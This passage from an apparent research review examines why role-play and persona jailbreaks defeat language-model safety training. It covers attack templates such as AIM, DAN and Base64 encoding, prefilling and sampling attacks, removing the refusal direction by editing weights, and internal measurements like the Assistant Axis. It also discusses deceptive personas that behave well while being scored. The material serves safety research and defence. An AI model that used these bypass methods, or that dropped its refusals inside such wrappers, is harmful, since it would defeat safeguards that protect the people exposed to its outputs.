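| Enthusiastic opening | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| "Hello!" as the opening | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
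| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |

AIM succeeded on 86% of the 317 held-out requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, so the result from the 32 curated examples was not a fluke.

The best evidence for competing objectives comes from the controls. The inverted rules kept the format of the original prompt but suggested apologies and disclaimers instead of forbidding them. Successes on GPT-4 fell from eight of the 32 requests to none, so the content of the rules must have mattered. The evidence on openings is weaker for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4, the enthusiastic sentence succeeded on seven requests and "Hello!" on two, compared with nine and one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

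AIM combines a persona, instructions to be immoral and a label before each answer. Wei and colleagues didn't test versions with one of these removed, so its 75% is a result for the whole template. Evil Confidant has similar elements, a remorseless character and a fixed label, but it got nothing from GPT-4. Competing objectives can't explain that difference without another factor, such as better wording in AIM or specific training by OpenAI against Evil Confidant.

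AIM had a 0% success rate on Claude, but that doesn't show that Claude could tell harmful role-play from harmless. When Wei and colleagues put a harmless question about unicorns inside each wrapper, Claude failed to answer it under AIM and Evil Confidant. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the model seems to have been reacting to the wrapper. They also write that every role-play attack had a 0% success rate on Claude, but their results show three successes in 32 for the Developer Mode prompt with a rant.

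Other methods still worked on Claude. Prompts that combined Base64 with some of the competing-objectives techniques succeeded on up to 84% of the curated requests with Claude, and on 94% with GPT-4. For each of the three models and each curated request, at least one attack produced a harmful answer.

AIM's success on OpenAI's models didn't last. When *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested AIM on another set of requests, the template succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna and never on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The paper suggests that OpenAI had probably patched its models against such a popular prompt, but that can't explain the failure on Llama 2, which is Meta's model.

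### The first few tokens

Wei and colleagues thought that the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest, but they could not examine the probabilities inside GPT-4 or Claude. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined such probabilities in two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, comparing each base model with its safety-trained version. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful questions with one of two stock refusal phrases.

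Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model at each token of a harmful answer. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts, and left the model's predictions for the rest of a harmful answer close to the base model's. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

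Ordinary tests can miss the problem, as an extreme case in the paper shows. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is then 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks safe. But if something else supplies the first token, the model will complete the harmful answer.

The opening words of a reply also strongly affected a model without safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the questions. When the researchers started its replies with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The base model had seen enough refusals in ordinary text to continue one.

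Prefilling the safety-trained Llama's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time. Prefilling 40 tokens raised the rate to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training produces this pattern. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't trained to recover from one. The researchers then trained the model on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. This reduced the rate with five prefilled tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the rate with 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%.

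The same training helped against an attack that uses no prefilled text. Before the training, changing the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens produced harmful replies to 54.9% of the questions; afterward, it did so for 11.3%. If safety depends heavily on the first tokens, an unlucky random choice of those tokens can bypass it. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues got answers from Llama 2 by sending plain requests 100 times.

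The paper's attacks did not include persona prompts, so applying its findings to role-play is an inference. The inference is reasonable for templates that fix the first words of the reply, as AIM does with its label. An in-character opening can also replace a stock refusal phrase without an explicit rule about wording. But ChatGPT sometimes refused "even as DAN", so a reply in character can still be a refusal.

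The Developer Mode prompt with a rant is harder to explain this way. It worked on half of the curated requests with GPT-4, even though the prompt called for a reply that opened with a rant about the request, which is close to a refusal.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both cases in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to continue whatever it has begun. Once a refusal has started, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. In ordinary supervised training, the training signal on the correct token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. The signal falls from 0.9 at *p* = 0.1 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99.

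Their proof assumes that *p* gets close to 1 after the first few tokens. In the two Llama base models they measured, it rose sharply and then settled at around 0.5, so later tokens still provide a fair amount of training signal. The argument therefore explains why training favours the beginning of a reply better than it explains why the rest changes so little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to training signals that are strong for early tokens and weaker for later ones.

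The tendency to continue earlier text also applies to harmful text. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal and had the model continue from there. The model could switch to a harmful answer even after a long refusal. They conclude that making refusals deeper is not enough, and that a model must also learn to break off harmful text wherever it begins. A chat user can't edit the reply this way, but can try to get the model to make the switch itself by asking for a rant and then an answer.

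Not all newer training is shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that, on safety questions, they differ strongly from the base model throughout the reply, but differ very little on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but has the model assess the request before answering, so most of the change from the base model is in that assessment.

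### Later tests and refinements

More recent experiments have tried to test the two hypotheses directly. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report empirical support for mismatched generalization. They attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an expert persona and two demands about the form of the reply, using ten prompts in each of seven categories, including phishing. One of the two demands alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, while the persona and both demands together succeeded 71.4% of the time. They think safety training had covered these elements separately but not in combination, and that the combination overloaded the model's safety reasoning.

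The evidence for the overload explanation is thin. The study tested one model, and its two success rates are exactly 1/7 and 5/7 because it counted the categories in which the attack succeeded. It inferred the overload from these rates and did not measure it. The two formal demands also reached 5/7 (71.4%) without the persona, so adding the persona made no difference.

Combining jailbreak elements would work better than using one alone even if safety training generalized perfectly. In the worked example, the odds of refusing a plain request are 13.6 to 1. Suppose two elements each cut the reference odds of refusal to a fifth. With either one alone, the model still refuses 73% of the time, but with both it refuses only 35% of the time. The reward gap is 4β in every case. A tester might therefore see two apparently harmless tricks become dangerous together, even though the safety training generalized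 to the pair as well as to each trick alone.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) is a better test of generalization because it varies the training. The researchers used prompts that break off partway through a text, which models tend to complete. They trained a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished text and tested it on other kinds. Most of the other kinds became more likely to draw harmful text than before, apparently because the training had taught the model to recognize certain surface patterns. The paper also attributes the jailbreaks to competing objectives, since refusing abruptly conflicts with continuing a text coherently. The two hypotheses are therefore hard to separate even in an experiment designed around generalization.

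Attacks that exploit conflicting goals and those that exploit gaps in safety training may differ in how useful their output is to the attacker. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of models further trained on data containing jailbreaks, compared how often models refused with their replies' StrongREJECT scores, which measure how useful a reply is to an attacker. For most attacks, fewer refusals went with higher scores. But many mismatched-generalization attacks, which exploit gaps in safety training, scored much lower than their refusal rates suggested, probably because ciphers and rare languages made the answers worse. The paper warns that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at those encodings and languages.

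Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for competing objectives inside two small models and found some components that promote refusal and others that promote continuing the text.

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) add a third cause, lack of robustness. They picture a model's training as overlapping regions of text. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful replies overlap. Mismatched generalization arises in regions that pretraining covered but safety training didn't, and lack of robustness in regions that safety training covered with too few examples. The third cause differs from the second only in degree, since in both cases the model has had too little practice at refusing. Peláez-González and colleagues also need a class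 for mixed attacks, and they say the specific reasons for these failures remain "insufficiently understood".

### Predictions and relabelling

Mismatched generalization predicts that an encoding should work as a jailbreak only on a model that can read it. Base64 succeeded on 34% of the curated requests with GPT-4, but on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against this attack because it couldn't follow the encoding, which made 91% of its replies unclear.

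If competing objectives explain why a prompt works, it should stop working without the instruction that conflicts with refusing, and the results with inverted rules support this. Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger won't solve the problem, because the conflict is part of the training objective. Even during safety training, the method behind OpenAI's early chatbots penalized the model for moving away from its earlier text predictions. Yet AIM's success rate fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero within about a year. The conflict could persist even when a particular prompt fails, so this part of the hypothesis is hard to test with old templates.

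Neither hypothesis predicts which of two similar personas will work, or how often. Researchers often choose between the hypotheses by looking at how an attack is built. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks this way before testing a detector on them, and *SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses the two names as headings for safety scores. Sorting attacks by how they are built helps vary a test set, but it doesn't show why any of them succeeded.

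The hypotheses sometimes label a result without explaining it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) told four models that they were doing authorized security testing and recorded no refusals of the content in 400 runs. The paper calls this result consistent with Wei and colleagues' framework. An earlier draft had reported that Claude Sonnet refused 42% of the time, but an audit traced those apparent refusals to capacity failures on Anthropic's servers. The framework would have fit a 42% refusal rate equally well, because it allows safety training to prevail over competing goals in some cases and not in others.

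Xie and colleagues define an implicit reward as log(π/π_ref), which measures how much training changed a reply's probability. With an open model, someone who has the versions from before and after training can therefore measure the two quantities in the worked example separately. If a wrapper lowers the reference probability of refusing but leaves the reward gap unchanged, competing objectives is the better description. If the gap shrinks, mismatched generalization is the better description. Someone who sees only the model's replies would see fewer refusals in either case. Wei and colleagues had no access to the base versions of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

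Neither hypothesis explains well why a model writes phishing text when the request looks harmless. When a fraudster asks for a payroll reminder without saying why, the model writes it because its training worked as intended and a sensible reward favours answering such a request. The hypotheses fit better when the purpose is visible and the model writes the message anyway. GPT-3.5, for example, refused an open request for a scam text, then supplied examples when playing the character AIM.

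## The chatbot as a player of characters

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of persona prompts to a clash between training objectives, but this doesn't explain why inventing a character is such a good way to cause one. Another account is that a language model can continue text in almost anyone's voice, and the helpful assistant is just one of those voices.

The pseudonymous writer Janus argued for this view in *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In the 2010s, theorists had compared imagined AI designs, such as an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that follows orders and an oracle that answers questions. *janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains Janus's claim that a language model is more like a set of rules for how text unfolds than any of these. On this view, a character in the text can have goals that the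 model itself doesn't have. The same model will write both sides of a quarrel, and both characters disappear when the scene changes.

In 2023, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds also described chatbots in terms of role play. The word "player" can mislead, though, because it suggests an actor behind the roles with wishes of its own, and Janus saw no evidence of one.

Simulator theory is about everything a model writes, including its ordinary refusals. The "GPT simulator" prompts are one kind of request and share only the word "simulator" with the theory. In the theory, the model simulates text, so it doesn't need to contain a working copy of whatever it imitates.

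Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe chatbot training similarly in *The Assistant Axis*. Pretraining lets a model play many characters by predicting what each would say. Later training teaches it to play one character, which they call the Assistant.

### Why an outlaw would answer

Any text contains clues about who is speaking. A model trained to predict text has to use them, because a judge and a pickpocket would finish the same sentence differently. If the clues point to an outlaw, a refusal is an unlikely next line, since outlaws in stories seldom refuse a request on the grounds that it breaks the rules.

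*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Nardo posted online in March 2023, expresses this as a weighted mixture of characters. In simple notation, for a text *x* and a possible reply *y*,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid c, x)$$

Here *P*(*c* | *x*) is the weight that the text so far gives to the character *c*, and the last term is how likely that character is to give the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two characters: an assistant who refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and an outlaw who refuses 5% of the time. If a plain request gives the outlaw a weight of 0.02, the model refuses 93% of the time. If a persona prompt raises that weight to 0.9, the model refuses only 14% of the time, even though each character's own refusal rate is unchanged.

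The character may also affect how good the answer is. Nardo argues that calling a character a genius with an IQ of 9,000 can make a model's answers worse, because such a description suggests fiction, where supposed geniuses often make silly mistakes. By the same reasoning, an extravagantly wicked character might answer like a film villain, with menace but little detail. That would fit the persona's empty reply in Souly and colleagues' paper, but they did not test this explanation.

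A weakness of the mixture theory, raised in a comment under Nardo's post, is that the same probabilities can be split into characters in many different ways, which could make the theory arbitrary or trivial. One could say that the outlaw was speaking when ChatGPT answered as DAN, and that the assistant had come back when it refused "even as DAN". Because the theory fits both outcomes equally well, it can't predict either one unless there is some way to tell which character is active without looking at whether the model complied.

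### The Waluigi conjecture

Nardo goes further and conjectures that training a model to have some trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the mischievous counterpart of the amiable Luigi in Nintendo's games.

Nardo gives three versions of the argument. First, rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a rule also suggests a character who breaks it. Second, it takes a lot of information to specify which traits matter in a character, but little more to specify a character with the opposite traits. Third, stories that have a hero usually also have an enemy with the reverse qualities. If this is right, the film club's training against spoilers also taught its chatbot clearly what someone who loves to spoil films is like.

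Nardo calls DAN the perfect Waluigi to ChatGPT's training. On this reading, a jailbreak brings out a rebellious character that was consistent with the text all along, rather than persuading a well-behaved character to misbehave.

Nardo also conjectures that the switch goes only one way. A rebel may pretend to be polite, so a polite reply is weak evidence against a hidden rebel, while a single rude reply rules out a character who is always polite. The switch becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in widely shared conversations from early 2023 and did not become friendly again. But people had more reason to share those conversations than dull ones, so the examples are poor evidence of how often this happened.

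Commenters found a mistake in the probability argument. Suppose the good character always writes A, the pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and both start equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the good character. After ten As, the probability that the pretender is speaking is 1 in 1,025. Before any text is written, the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half, however long the text runs.

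Others replied that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If it could read only the last ten letters, the pretender's probability would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and a B would eventually appear. With a memory of 1,000 letters, however, the chance of a B at each step would be around 1 in 2<sup>1001</sup>, which in practice means never. A pretender who slipped up less often would be harder to rule out. Nardo conceded in the comments that such switches "aren't inevitable", because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

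Nardo also argues that training on human feedback can't remove a deceptive character, who behaves well while people are scoring the replies and so earns the same reward as a sincere one. A commenter answered that equal reward doesn't make the deceptive character stronger. For training to make the problem worse, something has to favour the deceptive character specifically, and Nardo's post does not identify it. A later forum post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, also limits the conjecture. If a trait is simple and both it and its opposite are already common in the training text, training for the trait should not make the opposite easier to bring out, because the opposite was already easy to find.

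The results from *Do Anything Now* don't support the conjecture either. Dolly answered most forbidden questions without any training on human preferences, so that training clearly didn't cause it to answer them. If the conjecture were right, more training should make DAN easier to elicit, but users found the opposite. By November 2023, the prompts built around rebellious characters mostly failed on GPT-3.5. A safeguard outside the model could explain those failures. A direct test would give the same persona prompt to one model before and after safety training.

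### Measuring the Assistant

Researchers can look for a character inside a model instead of inferring it from the replies. As a model processes a token, each of its layers, or stages of processing, computes a long list of numbers called internal states or activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a consistent difference between two groups of points defines a direction.

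Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) used this idea for single character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It takes the model's average internal state **h** when the trait is present and subtracts the average when it is absent:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

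Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its internal states as it writes, which strengthens the trait, or by subtracting it, which suppresses the trait. They can also use *v* to measure how strongly the trait is present without steering the model.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B (Google), Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta). Each model played 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle. For each role, it answered the same 240 questions under five different system messages, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's internal states for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

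The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two models' role positions along it. Ghosts, bards and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, they were also close to the consultants' end, within 0.03 of that end on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles. On the next nine directions, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

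The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average internal state of the default Assistant minus the average for the roles. They can measure a model's position on this axis while it answers a harmless question, which gives a sign of the character that doesn't depend on whether the model complied. The mixture formula lacked such a sign. The axis captures only part of what happens inside a model, since all the role directions together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in ordinary chat replies.

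Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the axes from two chatbots and used them to steer the chatbots' base models towards the Assistant. Given the words "My job is to", the steered models more often continued with helpful occupations such as therapist and consultant. This fits the idea that chatbot training builds the Assistant out of human characters the model had learned in pretraining.

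Steering the trained models away from the Assistant made them less likely to keep that identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

### Persona jailbreaks on the axis

To test jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from an existing dataset that covers 44 kinds of harm. The personas were characters likely to help with the request, such as an extremist asked about tactics. The three models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. A language model judged whether the replies were harmful, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies.

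Steering the models towards the Assistant considerably reduced harmful replies. The models usually still answered but changed the content. For example, when playing an eco-extremist, Llama stopped proposing sabotage and suggested organizing a boycott instead.

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers also tried a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

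$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, nothing changes. If the position is 2, the formula adds 3*v*, which moves the position to 5. The researchers applied the formula at several layers at once in Qwen and Llama. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a 60% cut, a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time.

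This is good evidence that position on the axis affects harmful compliance, because the prompts stayed the same and only the internal states changed, but it does not show that position is the only factor. In another experiment, each model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the model had been from the Assistant in its first reply, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring those figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

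Which character the chatbot played also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful characters possible but not inevitable.

Lu and colleagues also examined what moved a model along the axis during long conversations. The user's latest message strongly predicted where the next reply would fall (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far it would move from the previous reply. If the latest message matters most, a persona set up at the start may fade as the user turns to other things. This could be why people using DAN kept reminding ChatGPT to stay in character.

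### Characters that models play badly

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested leading models on a benchmark of characters from across the moral range and found that they portrayed villains less faithfully than good characters. The models had the most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, and a model's general skill at conversation did not reliably predict how well it played a villain. The paper attributes the problem to a conflict with safety training.

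*RoleCDE* (2026) found a similar effect when a character's values conflicted with ordinary morality. Even when explicitly told to play the role, models tended to choose what was moral over what the character would do. This tendency varied a good deal with the type of role, but hardly at all with the difficulty of the dilemma.

These results are evidence against the simplest form of the theory, in which the prompt alone decides which character the model plays. They fit better with the idea that training has drawn the model towards one character, and that it keeps some of that character's values when it plays others. Lu and colleagues reach a similar view, that training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

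A model that plays villains badly can still produce harmful text. *Too Good to be Bad* measured how faithfully models played their characters, but a jailbreak only requires the model to answer the question. A chatbot might play a confidence trickster as implausibly kind and still write a workable scam email for him, because the email only has to sound like it came from a bank.

Roles can also make models safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as mother or judge, on the theory that a role conveys both values and an understanding of how to apply them. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. This result is consistent with the idea that the character matters, but the method also had role-playing critics review each reply and send it back for revision.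 The repeated checking could have produced much of the improvement regardless of the roles.

### Playing a part or following orders

A more modest explanation is that a model trained to follow instructions might obey a persona prompt's task and rules without the character making any difference. Instructions alone can have an effect, since Wei and colleagues sometimes jailbroke GPT-4 without any persona, using rules that forbade refusal wording.

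One finding fits both explanations. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied models that wrote out their reasoning before answering in a role. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports that these models sometimes acknowledged the safety risk in their reasoning and complied anyway, so the role had not simply hidden the risk from them. The model could have been playing someone who doesn't care about the risk, or it could have noticed the risk and given priority to its instructions.

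To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change the character and leave the instructions alone, or the other way round.

| Change | If the character matters | If only the instructions matter |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the outlaw with a law-abiding person and keep every rule about the reply | Fewer harmful replies | No difference |
| Keep the outlaw and remove the rules | Some harmful replies remain | Back to the rate for plain requests |
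| Steer the model towards the Assistant and leave the prompt alone | Fewer harmful replies, with the rules on format still obeyed | No drop unless the model also follows instructions less well |

The comparison between the angel and the demon comes close to the first test, because the same harmful questions followed both roles and the demon still did worse. Shen and colleagues' example of the sexual companion who refused to write campaign emails supports the same conclusion.

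Under the modest explanation, "act as a demon" could count as another instruction, which a model would naturally follow by saying demonic things. To follow it, though, the model has to work out what a demon would say, which is most of what the character theory claims. The two explanations differ clearly only when the instructions are limited to matters such as the task and the layout of the reply.

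Activation capping provides the best evidence on the third test. Harmful replies fell by more than half, while the models did about as well as before on an instruction-following benchmark. In the eco-extremist example, the steered model still listed tactics as asked, but lawful ones. However, the benchmark used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether the models still followed the rules inside the jailbreak prompts. Checking the replies to those prompts for both harm and format would settle that. The Assistant Axis may also include some general reluctance to cause harm that has little to do with playing a character.

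Chowdhury and colleagues removed parts of the wrapper separately and found that the persona text added less than the scenario and the rules. This supports the modest explanation for the prompts they tested, which were set in professional work such as military intelligence and historical analysis. A military analyst is not known for ignoring rules, so the experiment does not show how much a character like DAN or AIM would have added.

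## What happens inside the model when role-play removes a refusal

A wrapper might remove a refusal by making a harmful request register as harmless inside the model, or by preventing a refusal even though the request still registers as harmful. Qin and colleagues observed that models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a risk before the models complied, which fits the second explanation better. But a model's written reasoning may not match what it computes. Researchers can get more direct evidence by examining its internal states.

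### The refusal direction

The usual method is a difference of means, as with persona vectors. Researchers subtract a model's average internal state for a set of harmless requests from its average for a set of harmful ones:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests, so *r* mostly reflects the difference between the two sets. The film club could compare questions about how films end with questions about who directed them. If the questions about endings were also much longer, *r* would partly reflect length, so the two sets should differ only in the property being studied.

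Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 requests of each kind and computed a difference at every layer for each chat-template token between the request and the reply. They then chose the difference that best controlled refusals on another 32 requests of each kind while changing other behaviour least. The chosen difference is the model's refusal direction, a direction in its internal states whose strength influences whether it refuses.

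The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of every internal state that lay along the refusal direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe text. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Someone with access to a model's weights can edit them to make the removal permanent, which a chat user can't do. On Qwen 7B, this edit had an attack success rate of 79.2%, compared with 28.4% for human-written jailbreak prompts and 7.0% for plain requests. On Llama 2 7B, the edit succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system message, but only 22.6% with Llama's default one, which contains safety guidelines. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same system message throughout.

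Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). A single direction is therefore a good way to control refusal, but it doesn't fully describe how a model produces a refusal.

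### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference between the two sets could reflect the harm, the coming refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, looking at the last token of the request and the last template token before the reply.

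At the end of the request, the internal states grouped mainly by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer had states similar to those of the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the template, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse or answer, and those same answered requests had states similar to those of harmless requests. When the researchers left out the template tokens, Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Llama 2's fell from 100% to 85.3%.

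Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals had different effects. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Pushing the model's internal states along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction still gave "No". This suggests that the two directions carry different information.

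The researchers also examined three kinds of jailbreak: token strings found by automated search, persuasive rewording, and templates that surround the request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the model keeping its "internal belief" that the request is harmful. More cautiously, the model's internal states as it processes the request still resemble those for other harmful requests.

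They found that refusal directions were fairly similar across different kinds of harm. This is compatible with the 11 distinct directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, because those 11 categories also include refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for these other refusals.

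### Matched requests in four wrappers

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Chowdhury and colleagues focused on role-play. They used four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B) and wrote four wrappers that cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, an operator playing the attacker in a security exercise, and a historian of security breaches.

The researchers took 920 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions in the same place in the same wrapper, so a difference between the model's average internal states for the two versions should come mostly from the harmful aim rather than the surrounding story.

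The table gives refusal rates for the harmful requests, averaged over the four wrappers:

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates, which had ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, fell to between 0% and 10.4%. The historian wrapper reduced refusals least on the first three models, which still refused 12.7% to 21.0% of the requests that used it.

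The exact size of the fall is uncertain because, for three of the models, a program counted refusals by searching for set phrases and signs of step-by-step instructions. It recorded Gemma as refusing only 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests. In separate runs on about half of those requests, with a language model judging the replies, the figure was 98.8%. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in judging method.

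The second problem is that plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while wrapped requests had none. Gemma's refusals also fell, even though it doesn't accept system messages and so had none in either condition.

The wrappers still had a large effect in the separate runs, which also kept the system-message policy the same and measured harmful compliance as well as refusals. On AdvBench, harmful compliance rose from at most 4.5% for plain requests to 85.9–97.3% with a full wrapper. On HarmBench, it rose from 14.5–35.4% to 67.9–86.0%.

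### A score for the remaining signal

To find out what happened to the harm signal, Chowdhury and colleagues compared two differences of means. The first, *r*, is the difference between harmful and harmless requests without a wrapper. The second, δ, is the same difference inside a wrapper. The projection score measures how much of *r* is left in δ:

$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

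The top of the fraction is the sum of the two lists of numbers multiplied entry by entry, and the bottom is the squared length of *r*. The researchers also add a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and a score of 0 means nothing remains along that direction.

Suppose each internal state had only two numbers, with *r* = (3, 4) and δ = (2, −1). The score would be (2 × 3 + (−1) × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 2/25 = 0.08. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is still there, with δ about 45% as long as *r*, but it is now almost at right angles to *r*, with a cosine of 0.18. Multiplying the relative length by the cosine gives the same score, since 0.45 × 0.18 is about 0.08. If the wrapper had only shortened the difference to four fifths of its original length, the score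 would have been 0.8.

The researchers computed the score separately for requests that lost their refusal inside a wrapper and requests that kept it. These are the results for the last quarter of the layers:

| Test set and model | At the request, refusal lost | At the start of the reply, refusal lost | At the start of the reply, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
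| AdvBench, Gemma-2 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On AdvBench, the harm signal kept 0.75 to 0.80 of its unwrapped strength at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. Qwen3 showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.76 and 0.07, but it never refused a wrapped request, so there were no such refusals to compare.

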